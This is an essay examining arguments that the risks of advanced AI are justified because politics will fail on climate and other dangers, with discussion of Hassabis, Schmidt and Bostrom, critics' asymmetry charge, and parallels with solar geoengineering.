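# Hopes for AI and doubts about politics in arguments that risky AI is necessary

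## The argument that AI must do what politics will not

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and some philosophers who study it, think the world should accept its dangers because other serious problems will otherwise go unsolved. Climate change is the usual example, but they also cite disease, pandemics and war. They argue that governments have had decades to solve these problems and have not done so, whereas a capable enough AI could invent the energy source, drug or defence that would. "Advanced AI" here includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have all the cognitive abilities of a human being, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. The developers themselves say the two main dangers are that people could use such systems to cause harm, for example by designing toxins, and that humans could lose control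 of them.

The necessity argument, as it is called here, is the claim that the risks of building advanced AI are justified because no less risky way of removing some other great danger is available. Critics object that its supporters judge technology by its best case and politics by its worst. Setting out the argument in steps helps to test that objection.

1. There is a great danger, such as climate change.
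2. Political alternatives will not remove it in time.
3. Advanced AI can.
4. So the risks of AI itself are worth running.

A political alternative, such as a carbon tax or an arms treaty, reduces the danger mainly through laws, treaties, public spending or changed behaviour. The rival is a technical route, which works mainly through something AI invents, designs or runs. Both definitions include "mainly" because the categories overlap. A carbon tax works largely by getting people to buy new machines, and a new machine usually needs a permit.

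AI could help a great deal with climate change without being necessary for dealing with it. To show that AI is necessary, a speaker has to rule out every less risky way of getting the same result, and then show that the danger AI would address is worse than the risk it adds.

Premise 2 needs the most care, because "will not" is easily confused with "cannot". A carbon price charged by every large economy, for example, is possible in the sense that no law of nature prevents it. It is feasible if the relevant people, here mostly finance ministers and legislators, would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried to introduce it. It is likely only if they are also going to try. Someone can consistently believe that such a price is feasible and that nobody will introduce it, because the second belief is a forecast of what people will choose and leaves open what they could do.

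How much this distinction matters depends on who is speaking. An engineer with no influence over parliaments may reasonably treat their inaction as fixed and plan around it. A minister who calls a treaty hopeless because ministers will not sign it is in a different position, since ministers can help change that outcome. The heads of AI companies fall somewhere between the two, because they cannot pass laws but lawmakers listen to them.

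### Hassabis and the cavalry

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a 2024 Nobel laureate in Chemistry, went through most of these steps in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Using climate as his example, he saw no solution except more technology, including new kinds of energy that AI would help to develop. He did not think people would "get collective action together quick enough" to do anything meaningful. He said he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He described it as "almost like the cavalry" and said he thought "we need the cavalry today."

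Hassabis's hope starts with energy. In his view, if AI helps produce working fusion, much better batteries or new superconductors, energy would become clean and nearly free. Cheap energy would make desalination affordable and end water shortages, and with less scarcity people would have less to fight over. Technology would then both stand in for a climate treaty and remove one cause of the conflicts that make treaties hard. Hassabis did not claim that it would remove every cause. When Perrigo pressed him on inequality, he granted that people would probably still want power and that this "has to be addressed politically".

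He expected AI to help only "if we build AI correctly". He also described the danger of losing control of AI as significant, though unknown because eminent researchers disagree about it. Google sells the AI that his laboratory develops, so he has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check his premises but not to think them false.

Asked later in the interview what keeps him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation on AI, between countries and also between companies and researchers. His hope depends on building AI correctly, which itself calls for collective action, yet he had just said that collective action on climate would come too late. He had seen the connection himself. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris at which the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international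 and that the world seemed to find this very difficult: "Just look at climate." He could fairly add that the two cases differ in scale, since a handful of laboratories build the most capable AI, while nearly everyone on earth burns fuel. But he would have to argue that this difference makes AI rules feasible.

In 2026 Hassabis repeated both claims more forcefully. Speaking to Fortune (2026) in February, he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases and finding the materials to solve the energy crisis. In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people could manage the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time, and that they were not doing so. He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Laboratories would at first volunteer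 their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before they could be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to have the body at work before the end of the year. He has evidently not given up on politics. He is pessimistic about some political efforts but not others, and it is an open question whether he has good grounds for the distinction.

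Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, is more pessimistic about agreements on AI itself. He and Hassabis spoke together at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, though it would take coordination. Amodei agreed that he would like more time, but said that with geopolitical adversaries building the same technology it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He preferred to stop selling advanced chips to China, which the American government can do on its own, and was confident that the companies could then agree on a pace among themselves.

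Amodei's point is that AI is inevitable, which is easy to confuse with the claim that it is necessary. If rivals will build AI whatever one company does, that company may have a reason to keep going even if AI solves nothing. Someone who thinks the technology is coming anyway does not need to cite climate change to justify building it. Doubts about politics can also be a reason not to rush. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long essay on AI's dangers from the same month, Amodei doubted that social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. That essay treats weak institutions as a reason to fear AI, while the TIME interview treated them as a reason to want it.

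### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave a blunter version of the argument on 1 October 2024, at a summit on AI and energy held by the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt funds this think tank, as Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* noted. His interviewer asked whether the world could supply the electricity AI needs and still meet its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the goals would be missed anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

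ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* gives Schmidt's reasons. He listed some ways to make data centres less wasteful, such as better batteries and lower losses in power lines, but said the growth of AI would outweigh them all. He expected firms to save energy without being told to by governments, because they would want to avoid large electricity bills. He also hoped that AI would help to develop more efficient sources of energy, according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*. His argument is coherent enough: restraint would sacrifice a lot and save little, and the targets are out of reach anyway, so it makes sense to put the effort where a large gain is still possible.

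Schmidt stands to profit from the bet. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus pointed to Schmidt's large stake in companies that build AI. Schmidt has since started a firm, Bolt Data & Energy, to supply data centres with land, power and water. Blum (2026) reported that it is looking to build enough power capacity in West Texas for 7 million homes.

Schmidt's claim that we will miss the climate target "anyway" does not show that political effort achieves nothing, and restraint would be pointless only if that were so. Warming can be more or less severe, so a country that aims for net zero emissions in 2050 and reaches it in 2065 has still done a great deal of good. Schmidt's proposed remedy also adds to the danger, a drawback that Hassabis did not mention. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would produce 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about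 three times as much as they would without generative AI.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry, raised a different objection, that Schmidt was talking about "AI" as if it were one thing. The systems that use most of the power are general ones of the kind behind chatbots, while the systems that might help the climate could well be small and specialised. Marcus quoted the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who said that large language models are not the AI that climate work needs. Dietterich had the models of 2024 in mind, and today's are far stronger, but the logical point still holds. Anyone who claims that no less risky way is available has to rule out narrower, safer AI as well as treaties and taxes. Hassabis won his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and building it did not require AGI.

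### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward an academic form of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He was concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term survival, and above all with the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He reasoned that if superintelligence can be built, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. A superintelligence that arrives first and goes well could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology arrives first, people have to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

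Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. The chance of survival is 1 − *s* if superintelligence comes first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*), which is smaller, if nanotechnology does. But this comparison holds *s* fixed, and the main reason for waiting is to lower *s*. Suppose *n* is 5%, and the extra years of safety research cut *s* from 20% to 10%. Waiting then gives a survival chance of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, against 80% for building superintelligence first. "Great care" and "as soon as possible" therefore conflict, and which should take priority depends on the size of the two risks and how much waiting lowers *s*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) states more generally that delay tends to lower the total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it when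 the risk from AI is relatively low.

Premise 2 barely appears in the 2003 paper. Bostrom compared one technology with another and did not consider whether a treaty might control nanotechnology.

He returned to the subject in 2026 with a different measure of what is at stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient weighing a dangerous operation. There is no safe option, since some 170,000 people die every day as things are, and other technologies are making the world more dangerous. His simplest model counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought mortality at every age down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, lengthens the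 average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97%. Very little of that startling figure comes from any judgement about AI's safety. It comes from the size of the prize. If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the same sum would give a limit of about 33%.

Bostrom then considers more realistic models in which safety improves with time, and in many of them the best choice is a short pause just before full deployment. He writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

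### Who adopts what AI produces

A working invention must be adopted before it has its effect, and adoption involves approval, funding, manufacture, agreement, installation and public acceptance. None of the three men's arguments has a premise about adoption. "Advanced AI can" in premise 3 covers both finding a remedy and getting it into use, which are very different achievements, and nearly all the evidence the men offer is about finding one.

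AI may design Hassabis's fusion reactor, but people would still have to license the plant, find a site that the neighbours will tolerate, raise the money and connect it to a grid, and others would have to build the desalination works that turn cheap power into water. The problem is clearer in Schmidt's argument, because the "we" who are not organised to meet climate goals would also have to build the new power stations. He has a partial answer, since a firm that wants a smaller electricity bill doesn't need a treaty to make it buy a better machine. How widely that answer applies depends on the technology.

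Bostrom comes closest to discussing the matter. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. Yet in his models the death rate falls to its new low as soon as AGI is successfully launched. A delay of ten or twenty years would barely change the acceptable risk of 97%, because a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life, but unequal access would lower it a great deal. If the treatments reached one person in ten and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would drop to about 77%. If they reached one person in a hundred, it would drop to about 25%.

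With the missing step added, premise 3 is that advanced AI can produce a remedy and that the people who must approve it, pay for it and live with it will do so in time. This is harder to defend, because many of them are the same legislators, officials and voters we should expect to fail if premise 2 is true.

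## The charge of uneven assumptions

Critics answer the necessity argument with the asymmetry charge. They object that it rests on hopeful assumptions about the technical route and pessimistic ones about the political alternative, without a reason for the difference. People often have good grounds for treating two things differently, and a speaker who gives those grounds has answered the charge.

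Critics can mean any of four things by it:

- The speaker describes people as selfish or short-sighted when explaining the problem, and as cooperative when describing the cure.
- The speaker counts the obstacles to a treaty but leaves out adoption.
- The speaker meets great difficulty with more effort in engineering and with surrender in politics.
- The speaker gains from the conclusion.

A speaker can commit one of these faults without committing the rest, and some of them weaken an argument more than others.

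### Selfish in the diagnosis, cooperative in the cure

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), named this mistake the "inside/outside fallacy". They ask the reader to imagine a paper on constitutional theory that claims all officials are ambitious and try to maximise their power, then proposes that judges adopt certain rules to deal with the problem. But judges are officials. If the claim applies to them, they will choose whatever rules increase their own power, and nobody is left to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the writer has to explain why judges are an exception and stop making the claim about all officials.

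In Posner and Vermeule's account, the writer changes position halfway through. The writer diagnoses the problem from outside the system, like a political scientist, explaining what officials do by what they want, but then looks for a cure from inside it, next to the judge, asking what a good judge ought to do. Economists had faced the same difficulty earlier. They used to advise governments on the assumption that governments wanted to serve the public. When a later generation explained officials' behaviour as self-interested, it became unclear who would listen to the advice, which economists call the determinacy paradox. Posner and Vermeule conclude that anyone proposing a solution must say who will have an incentive to supply it, as well as what a benevolent planner would want.

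Suppose someone argues that governments will never agree to cut emissions because each would rather let the others pay, so AI should design a power grid to carry solar energy across thirty borders. The governments would still have to share the cost of the grid, and each would presumably rather let the others pay for that too. The same problem can arise with governments that are well-meaning but slow. Hassabis complained that collective action on climate would come too slowly, but slow governments will also be slow to license reactors, unless something about reactors leads them to act faster.

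The principle is older than Posner and Vermeule's paper. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended it in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. They argued that anyone who compares markets with governments should assume the same kind of people in both, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the institutions or from the assumptions. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to assume different kinds of people. Their approach, which uses economics to study politics, is called public choice, and Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, still count the principle among its pillars.

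Brennan and Buchanan allowed that people behave differently in different settings, as long as an analyst can trace the difference to the rules, and so to what each person gains or loses by a choice. For example, a minister who gains nothing by signing a climate treaty may gain votes by approving a plant that makes electricity cheaper. It is consistent to expect the minister to act differently in these two cases, because the incentives differ while the assumptions about the minister stay the same.

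They also defended assuming worse of people than the evidence warrants when designing safeguards. Someone who hires a builder may trust him completely and still have the contract written as if he were dishonest, in case he is. This is a sensible way to design safeguards, but not to forecast whether political alternatives will work in time, as premise 2 of the necessity argument does.

In *Getting Substantive* (2013), the law professor Charles Barzun replied that Posner and Vermeule had found a contradiction only by ignoring the differences between jobs. A proposal to punish diving in football more heavily assumes that players will cheat if they can and that referees will apply the penalty honestly. Nobody would call this inconsistent, since referees have a different role from players. Federal judges also have a different role from legislators, with life tenure and protected salaries.

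Posner and Vermeule had anticipated this. They said that tenure simply frees judges to follow their own preferences, and that when judges disagree, the best single predictor of a judge's vote is generally the party of the appointing president. Barzun allowed that this might be right. But it is a claim about how judges behave, and Posner and Vermeule had promised that their point was only about consistency.

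In *Adrian Vermeule responds to Charles Barzun on the inside/outside fallacy*, Vermeule said that an argument must be both logically consistent and plausible. A writer who exempts judges from the diagnosis may be consistent but implausible. Posner, in *Reply to Barzun on inside/outside*, added that a judge may well claim to be public-spirited, but then needs a theory other than James Madison's view that ambition must counteract ambition, which Posner reads as covering judges too. Barzun was not persuaded. In *Charles Barzun replies on inside/outside*, he argued that if a writer can escape the charge of inconsistency by making a factual claim, then the charge depends on whether that claim is true.

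The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because much depends on how broadly the speaker states the diagnosis. A writer who says that all officials are ambitious but judges are not has made a contradiction, which we can see without studying judges. A writer who says only that legislators are ambitious can consistently exempt judges, but needs evidence that judges are different. Similarly, the claim that people will not cooperate rules out the adoption of new technology as well as treaties. If the claim is only that governments will not sign a binding agreement on emissions, power companies could still buy batteries. Hassabis's remark about collective action sounds broad, though he may have meant something narrower.

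Posner and Vermeule list four ways out of the fallacy, and three of them have counterparts in arguments about AI. One is to assume that the people concerned, or some of them, are public-spirited after all. This makes the proposed solution more plausible but weakens the account of the problem, because public-spirited governments might have signed the treaty. Another is to suppose that people rise above their usual motives at extraordinary moments, as when an emergency leads a country to rewrite its constitution. Someone might likewise hope that the arrival of superintelligence will shock governments into working together. Posner and Vermeule regard such hopes as a *deus ex machina* unless the writer can explain how the change comes about. A shock strong enough to make governments share AI's inventions might also make them sign a treaty, and a bad enough flood could be such a shock.

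The way out they find most satisfying is to give people only advice that serves their own interests and that they have overlooked. They concede that the chances to do so may be rare, since private and public interest have to coincide without the person having noticed. Schmidt's prediction that firms will save energy to avoid large bills is an argument of this type. Inventors have an advantage over advisers here, because a cheap enough machine can make the two interests coincide where they did not before. (The fourth way out, in which a court declares that its own ruling sets no precedent, has no obvious counterpart.)

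If a critic proves this version of the charge, the argument fails as the speaker put it, but its conclusion may still be true. Posner and Vermeule themselves say that consistency settles little, since some consistent set of assumptions will usually support almost any proposal. A speaker can become consistent by being more optimistic about politics, which makes AI look less necessary, or more pessimistic about adoption, which makes AI look less useful.

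### Leaving out adoption

A speaker who forgets about adoption leaves a gap in the argument but does not necessarily contradict anything. The critic has shown that the speaker overestimates what AI can do about the danger, but not by how much.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes this objection about climate change. It argues that renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels and that the real barriers are social, economic and political, including vested interests and misinformation: "The issue isn't knowledge, it's action." A reader who commented on Marcus's post about Schmidt put it more bluntly: "AI won't save us from ourselves." Both go too far, because knowing how to cut emissions cheaply is different from knowing how to cut them at great expense. Renewables became cheap largely through engineering and manufacturing, and each fall in price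 reduced the political will needed to switch to them. Still, someone who expects AI to shrink the political problem should say how much of it will remain.

Some political decisions come before the invention. An AI system searching for the best solution needs a goal and a set of options it may consider. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives the example of world hunger. Somebody must decide whether the options include cancelling debts, changing trade treaties or redistributing food, and people who disagree about those policies will disagree about any plan built on them. But the paper also accepts that some uses of AI have goals and methods that hardly anyone disputes, and designing a better battery is surely one of them.

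The economist Harold Demsetz gave the classic account of this lopsided comparison in 1969. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he contrasts two ways of judging policy. In the "nirvana approach", an existing, imperfect arrangement is compared with an ideal one, and any discrepancy is taken as proof that the existing arrangement is inefficient. In the "comparative institution approach", real arrangements are compared with each other to find which copes best. Demsetz was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that markets do not invest properly in invention and that government or another nonprofit body should finance it. Hazlett writes in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* that Arrow was realistic about the problem but assumed a remedy that cost nothing.

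Demsetz was criticizing too much faith in government, whereas critics of the necessity argument complain of too little, but his objection applies to both. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrated it with two stories in *Alligators in Nirvana*, a 2019 speech. In one, which comes from the economist George Stigler, the judge of an opera competition between two singers hears the first make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

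Peirce's other story comes from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning, which mixes history with fiction. In the 1960s a computer scientist runs a program to work out the best prices for potatoes delivered to Moscow. He has had no time to visit the cold stores or ride on the delivery trucks. The program will work if the figures are reliable, if somebody can send the potatoes where it directs, and if its calculations fit the way people in the Soviet Union get things done, but it fails. One anecdote can't show how often clever plans fail this way, but it does show that a better algorithm would not have changed any of those three conditions.

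### Effort for engineering, surrender for politics

Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made a third version of the charge in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, against people who believe that AI might kill everyone. Grace caricatured a conversation among them. Some people proposed to prevent the disaster by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When others said this was ambitious, the first group answered that it was important and that they were very smart. After fifteen years the first group found it too hard and gave up. Somebody then suggested trying to stop the building of dangerous AI, and the group replied that they weren't delusional, since this would mean coordinating a great many people.

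Grace's strongest view was that "one shouldn't apply such different standards of ambition" to slowing AI down and to making it safe. She argued only that the first guess about whether slowing it down was right should be "probably". She did not claim that it would be easy, but she doubted that it was much harder than designing an acceptably safe version of a machine able to take over the world, and doing so before anyone built a dangerous one.

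Much of Grace's essay gives evidence that societies restrain technology more often than people suppose. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in very different countries largely avoid human cloning and the genetic alteration of babies, though those countries have no explicit agreement to do so. These examples are much more useful to someone who wants the world to refrain from something than to someone who wants it to act, for instance by rebuilding its power systems. They are also a problem for anyone who assumes that new technology will be adopted, because her list of restrained technologies includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food and medical research, where people hope that AI will produce remedies.

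Grace also questioned whether rivals must race to build AI. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Then she adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. If that chance is 50%, the average results are these:

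| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player should now do whatever the other does, so if both refrain, neither has a reason to build. With the same payoffs, each player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and refrain regardless if it is above 90%.

Grace invented the payoffs, so those thresholds mean nothing in themselves. But the model illustrates that how hard it is to get rivals to stop depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, which pessimists about politics tend to miss. Rivals who think the danger is slight will keep building, but someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous has some reason to expect that others can come to see the danger too.

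At most, this version shows that people have written off the political alternative too early. Past failure is weak evidence about whether a measure is feasible if hardly anyone tried to bring it about. The charge is therefore stronger against those who dismissed slowing AI down, which had few advocates when Grace wrote, than against Hassabis and Schmidt on climate, since governments have been negotiating about climate since the early 1990s. Unequal effort can also be reasonable for an engineer who has no influence on ministers. The heads of AI companies have less of an excuse, and Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what exactly prevents them from arranging a pause.

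### When the speaker gains

The last version of the charge is about the speaker rather than the argument. A comment under Marcus's post called it "really convenient" that Schmidt's opinion suited his economic self-interest. The opinion is convenient for him, but it could still be right.

A speaker's self-interest should count for more when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Anyone can find out whether governments have missed their emissions targets, so it hardly matters who points it out. Few outsiders can check a laboratory head's estimate of what the next model will discover, so a large financial stake is a good reason to ask for other evidence. That stake may also help explain why someone overlooked the need for discoveries to be adopted, but the critic first has to show that they did.

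People stand to gain more than money. Grace suspected less altruistic motives, including the hope that advanced AI would arrive in time to lengthen one's own life. The critics have interests too. Barzun observed that one could just as plausibly assume that academics are pursuing their colleagues' esteem, public influence or a larger salary. Having an interest is not enough to refute a claim, because most claims on both sides come from people who have one.

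### An illustration with invented numbers

The effect of leaving out adoption is easiest to see with numbers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose AI has a 0.8 chance of producing a remedy for some great danger. A speaker who assumes the remedy will be adopted will also put AI's chance of removing the danger at 0.8. The same speaker gives a treaty a 0.15 chance of being agreed and, if agreed, a 0.9 chance of working. The treaty's chance of removing the danger is then 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135, so AI looks about six times as likely to succeed.

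The AI route also depends on governments adopting the remedy. If the governments that have a 0.15 chance of agreeing to the treaty also have a 0.15 chance of adopting the remedy, the AI route's chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, which is slightly worse than the treaty's. If the chance of adoption is 0.5, the AI route's chance of success is 0.40, still about three times the treaty's. The two routes are equally likely to succeed when the chance of adoption is roughly 0.17.

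AI's own risk has yet to come off the total. Suppose the original danger is certain to strike unless something removes it. The AI route then does less expected harm than the treaty only if

*r* × *k* < 0.8*a* − 0.135,

where *a* is the chance of adoption, *r* is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe of its own, and *k* is how many times worse that catastrophe would be than the danger AI was meant to remove.

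| Chance of adoption | Chance that the AI route removes the danger | Highest acceptable AI risk if its catastrophe is equally bad | Highest acceptable AI risk if its catastrophe is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (taken for granted) | 0.80 | 66.5% | 6.65% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 26.5% | 2.65% |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | none | none |

Governments could try both routes, but this comparison treats them as rivals. Suppose the same governments that would sign the treaty would adopt the remedy, so the world has a 0.15 chance of getting both and otherwise gets neither. Trying both then removes the danger with a chance of 0.15 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.147, barely more than the 0.135 for the treaty alone. AI adds almost nothing because its remedy isn't adopted in the other 85% of cases. Now suppose the chance of adoption is 0.5, because many governments that refuse the treaty still adopt the remedy. Trying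 both then removes the danger with a chance of about 0.43. Nearly all of AI's value in this example comes from governments that reject the treaty but adopt the remedy, so a defender of the necessity argument needs to show that there would be many of them.

A critic can also easily get a low figure by counting steps. If adopting AI takes five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is just under 0.17. The AI route then no longer comes out ahead of the treaty, even though 70% sounds hopeful for each step. But a treaty also has steps, including ratification and compliance, and a critic who divides the AI route into five steps and the treaty into two has made an uneven comparison too.

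Consistency alone doesn't show which figure for adoption is right. Someone who writes 0.15 in both places is claiming that governments are exactly as unlikely to adopt an invention as to sign a treaty, and using the same number twice is no evidence for that claim. A figure of 0.15 might be about right for an inspection system that rival states must admit to their military bases, but it is probably too low for a battery that a power company can buy because it is cheap. Philosophers writing about solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, have already argued over when such differences in assumptions are justified.

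## The same dispute over solar geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection, the form of solar geoengineering that researchers discuss most, would imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption by spraying fine particles, usually of sulphur, into the upper atmosphere and replacing them as they dispersed. It would cost an estimated $2 billion to $10 billion a year, whereas moving the world to renewable energy would cost trillions a year. The particles would not reduce carbon dioxide, which would continue to acidify the oceans. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock. Several start-ups say they are developing the technology, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*.

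Philosophers have debated uneven assumptions more fully in the case of solar geoengineering than anywhere else, probably because its supporters are so openly pessimistic about politics. Paul Crutzen, the Nobel laureate whose 2006 article revived the idea, called lower emissions "by far the preferred way" to deal with the problem, but he called the hope that the world would now act decisively "a pious wish". He turned to geoengineering because he expected politics to fail, and Hassabis later turned to AI for the same reason.

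### Arming the future

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, set out Crutzen's reasoning in steps. Cutting emissions is the best policy, but governments have made little progress and show little sign of making more. People later this century may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad. They will be able to choose it only if serious research starts soon, so the research should start soon.

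Gardiner objected that this treats political inertia as a fixed feature of the world, when the inertia is itself the wrong that needs explaining. It consists of choices that people alive today are making, above all in rich countries. His explanation is that most of the harm from their emissions falls on other countries and later generations, so they gain by leaving others to bear it. The same temptation makes them too ready to accept arguments that excuse them, and he suspected that this was one. Saying that "we" are failing to cut emissions and may one day have to geoengineer helps to hide the problem, because the people who would have to decide about geoengineering are mostly not the people responsible for the failure to cut emissions.

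Gardiner argued that preparing for an emergency is morally different from preparing for one "brought about by one's own moral failure". Someone who puts others in danger through their own fault owes them more than a risky way out. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, for example, or a programme to resettle climate refugees. It could also try harder to prevent the emergency. Gardiner suggested, among other things, a "Manhattan Project" to produce very cheap clean energy by 2030, so he did not object to technical routes as such.

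He also asked why research into geoengineering would escape political inertia if that inertia is strong enough to make emission cuts, clean energy and compensation all hopeless. Research is cheap, which is the obvious reason, but even cheap research can meet resistance. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues report in *Solar geoengineering* (2022) that opposition from Indigenous people and environmentalists stopped a Harvard group's planned test over Sweden. Even if a research programme succeeded, governments would still have to agree on how much to cool the planet and who should pay for any damage.

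Gardiner argued against this reasoning by applying it to a family. Climate change may cause chaos, and fighting for survival would then be better than starving. The family can fight well only if it prepares, so it should take the children out of school now and train them in combat. He thought that devoting oneself to such a plan today would be evading responsibility. The example is a little unfair to Crutzen, since the family devotes its whole life to the backup plan, while geoengineering research could take a small share of what the world spends on climate. But it does capture the worry that people can end up preparing for failure instead of trying to prevent it. Gardiner added that research might encourage governments to delay cutting emissions and so bring on the emergency it was meant for.

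Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argued that if the only choice left is between catastrophic environmental harm and less harmful geoengineering, we ought to geoengineer. Gardiner had argued that even this might not follow, because some acts may be unthinkable, or may mar the life of anyone who does them, even when the alternative is worse. Freiman found this unpersuasive, since a decision has to account for the risk of *not* geoengineering. He also pointed out that someone who campaigns for emission cuts, but foresees that too few others will listen, can blamelessly research geoengineering as a backup plan.

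That answer works well for the campaigner, who has to take other people's inertia as given, but less well for a government that is declining to cut its own emissions. A conditional claim can also be true even if its condition is never met, so Freiman did not have to show that the world has run out of better choices. A supporter of the necessity argument does have to show this, because premise 2 asserts it.

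### Helping the poor by accident

Joshua Horton and David Keith made a more hopeful case in a 2016 chapter, "Solar Geoengineering and Obligations to the Global Poor", which the philosopher Marion Hourdequin outlines in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'* (2018). They argued that there is an obligation to reduce the harm from warming, because rich countries have gained most from fossil fuels and poor countries will suffer most. In their view, emission cuts will do little in the near term, and the cost falls hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on energy. Adaptation works only locally and is expensive, so it favours those who can afford it. Geoengineering is cheaper and its benefits are global. Horton and Keith concluded that there is an obligation to research it in the interest of developing countries, though other considerations could in principle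 outweigh it.

Clark, in *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering* (2023), treats the chapter as the leading example of an argument from political failure. The argument is that countries will probably keep cutting emissions too little, that the consequences will be terrible for the poor, and that geoengineering could soften them. The more pessimistic one is about emissions, the stronger the case becomes, because geoengineering has more harm to prevent.

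Countries such as the United States could pay for adaptation abroad or take on more of the burden of cutting emissions, but Hourdequin objected that Horton and Keith seemed to assume they would do neither. She questioned whether rich countries that care too little about the poor to do their fair share would put the poor first when developing and using geoengineering. This is the asymmetry charge in the form that Posner and Vermeule called the inside/outside fallacy. It accuses Horton and Keith of treating rich countries as selfish when explaining the problem but generous when proposing a solution.

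Horton and Keith had already answered this objection in their chapter, in a passage Hourdequin quoted just before raising it. They had written that "local actors pursuing local interests" might, if the intervention was properly designed, benefit the rest of the world "as a virtual by-product". Clark thinks this clears them of inconsistency. They assume throughout that rich countries will help poor ones only when it also suits themselves. Cutting emissions quickly and paying for adaptation abroad leave a rich country worse off in the short term, so it does too little of either. Cooling its own territory is worthwhile for it, and it can't do that with solar geoengineering without cooling other places too. Its motives are the same in both cases, but the policies affect its interests differently, which is a kind of difference Brennan and Buchanan allowed.

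With this answer, Horton and Keith no longer need to show that geoengineering puts the poor first, only that it would leave the poor better off than the same failure to cut emissions without geoengineering. Whether it would is an empirical question. Clark mentions a study which found that geoengineering could increase the risk of malaria in some developing countries, but suspects that going without it would be bad enough that geoengineering would still be an improvement.

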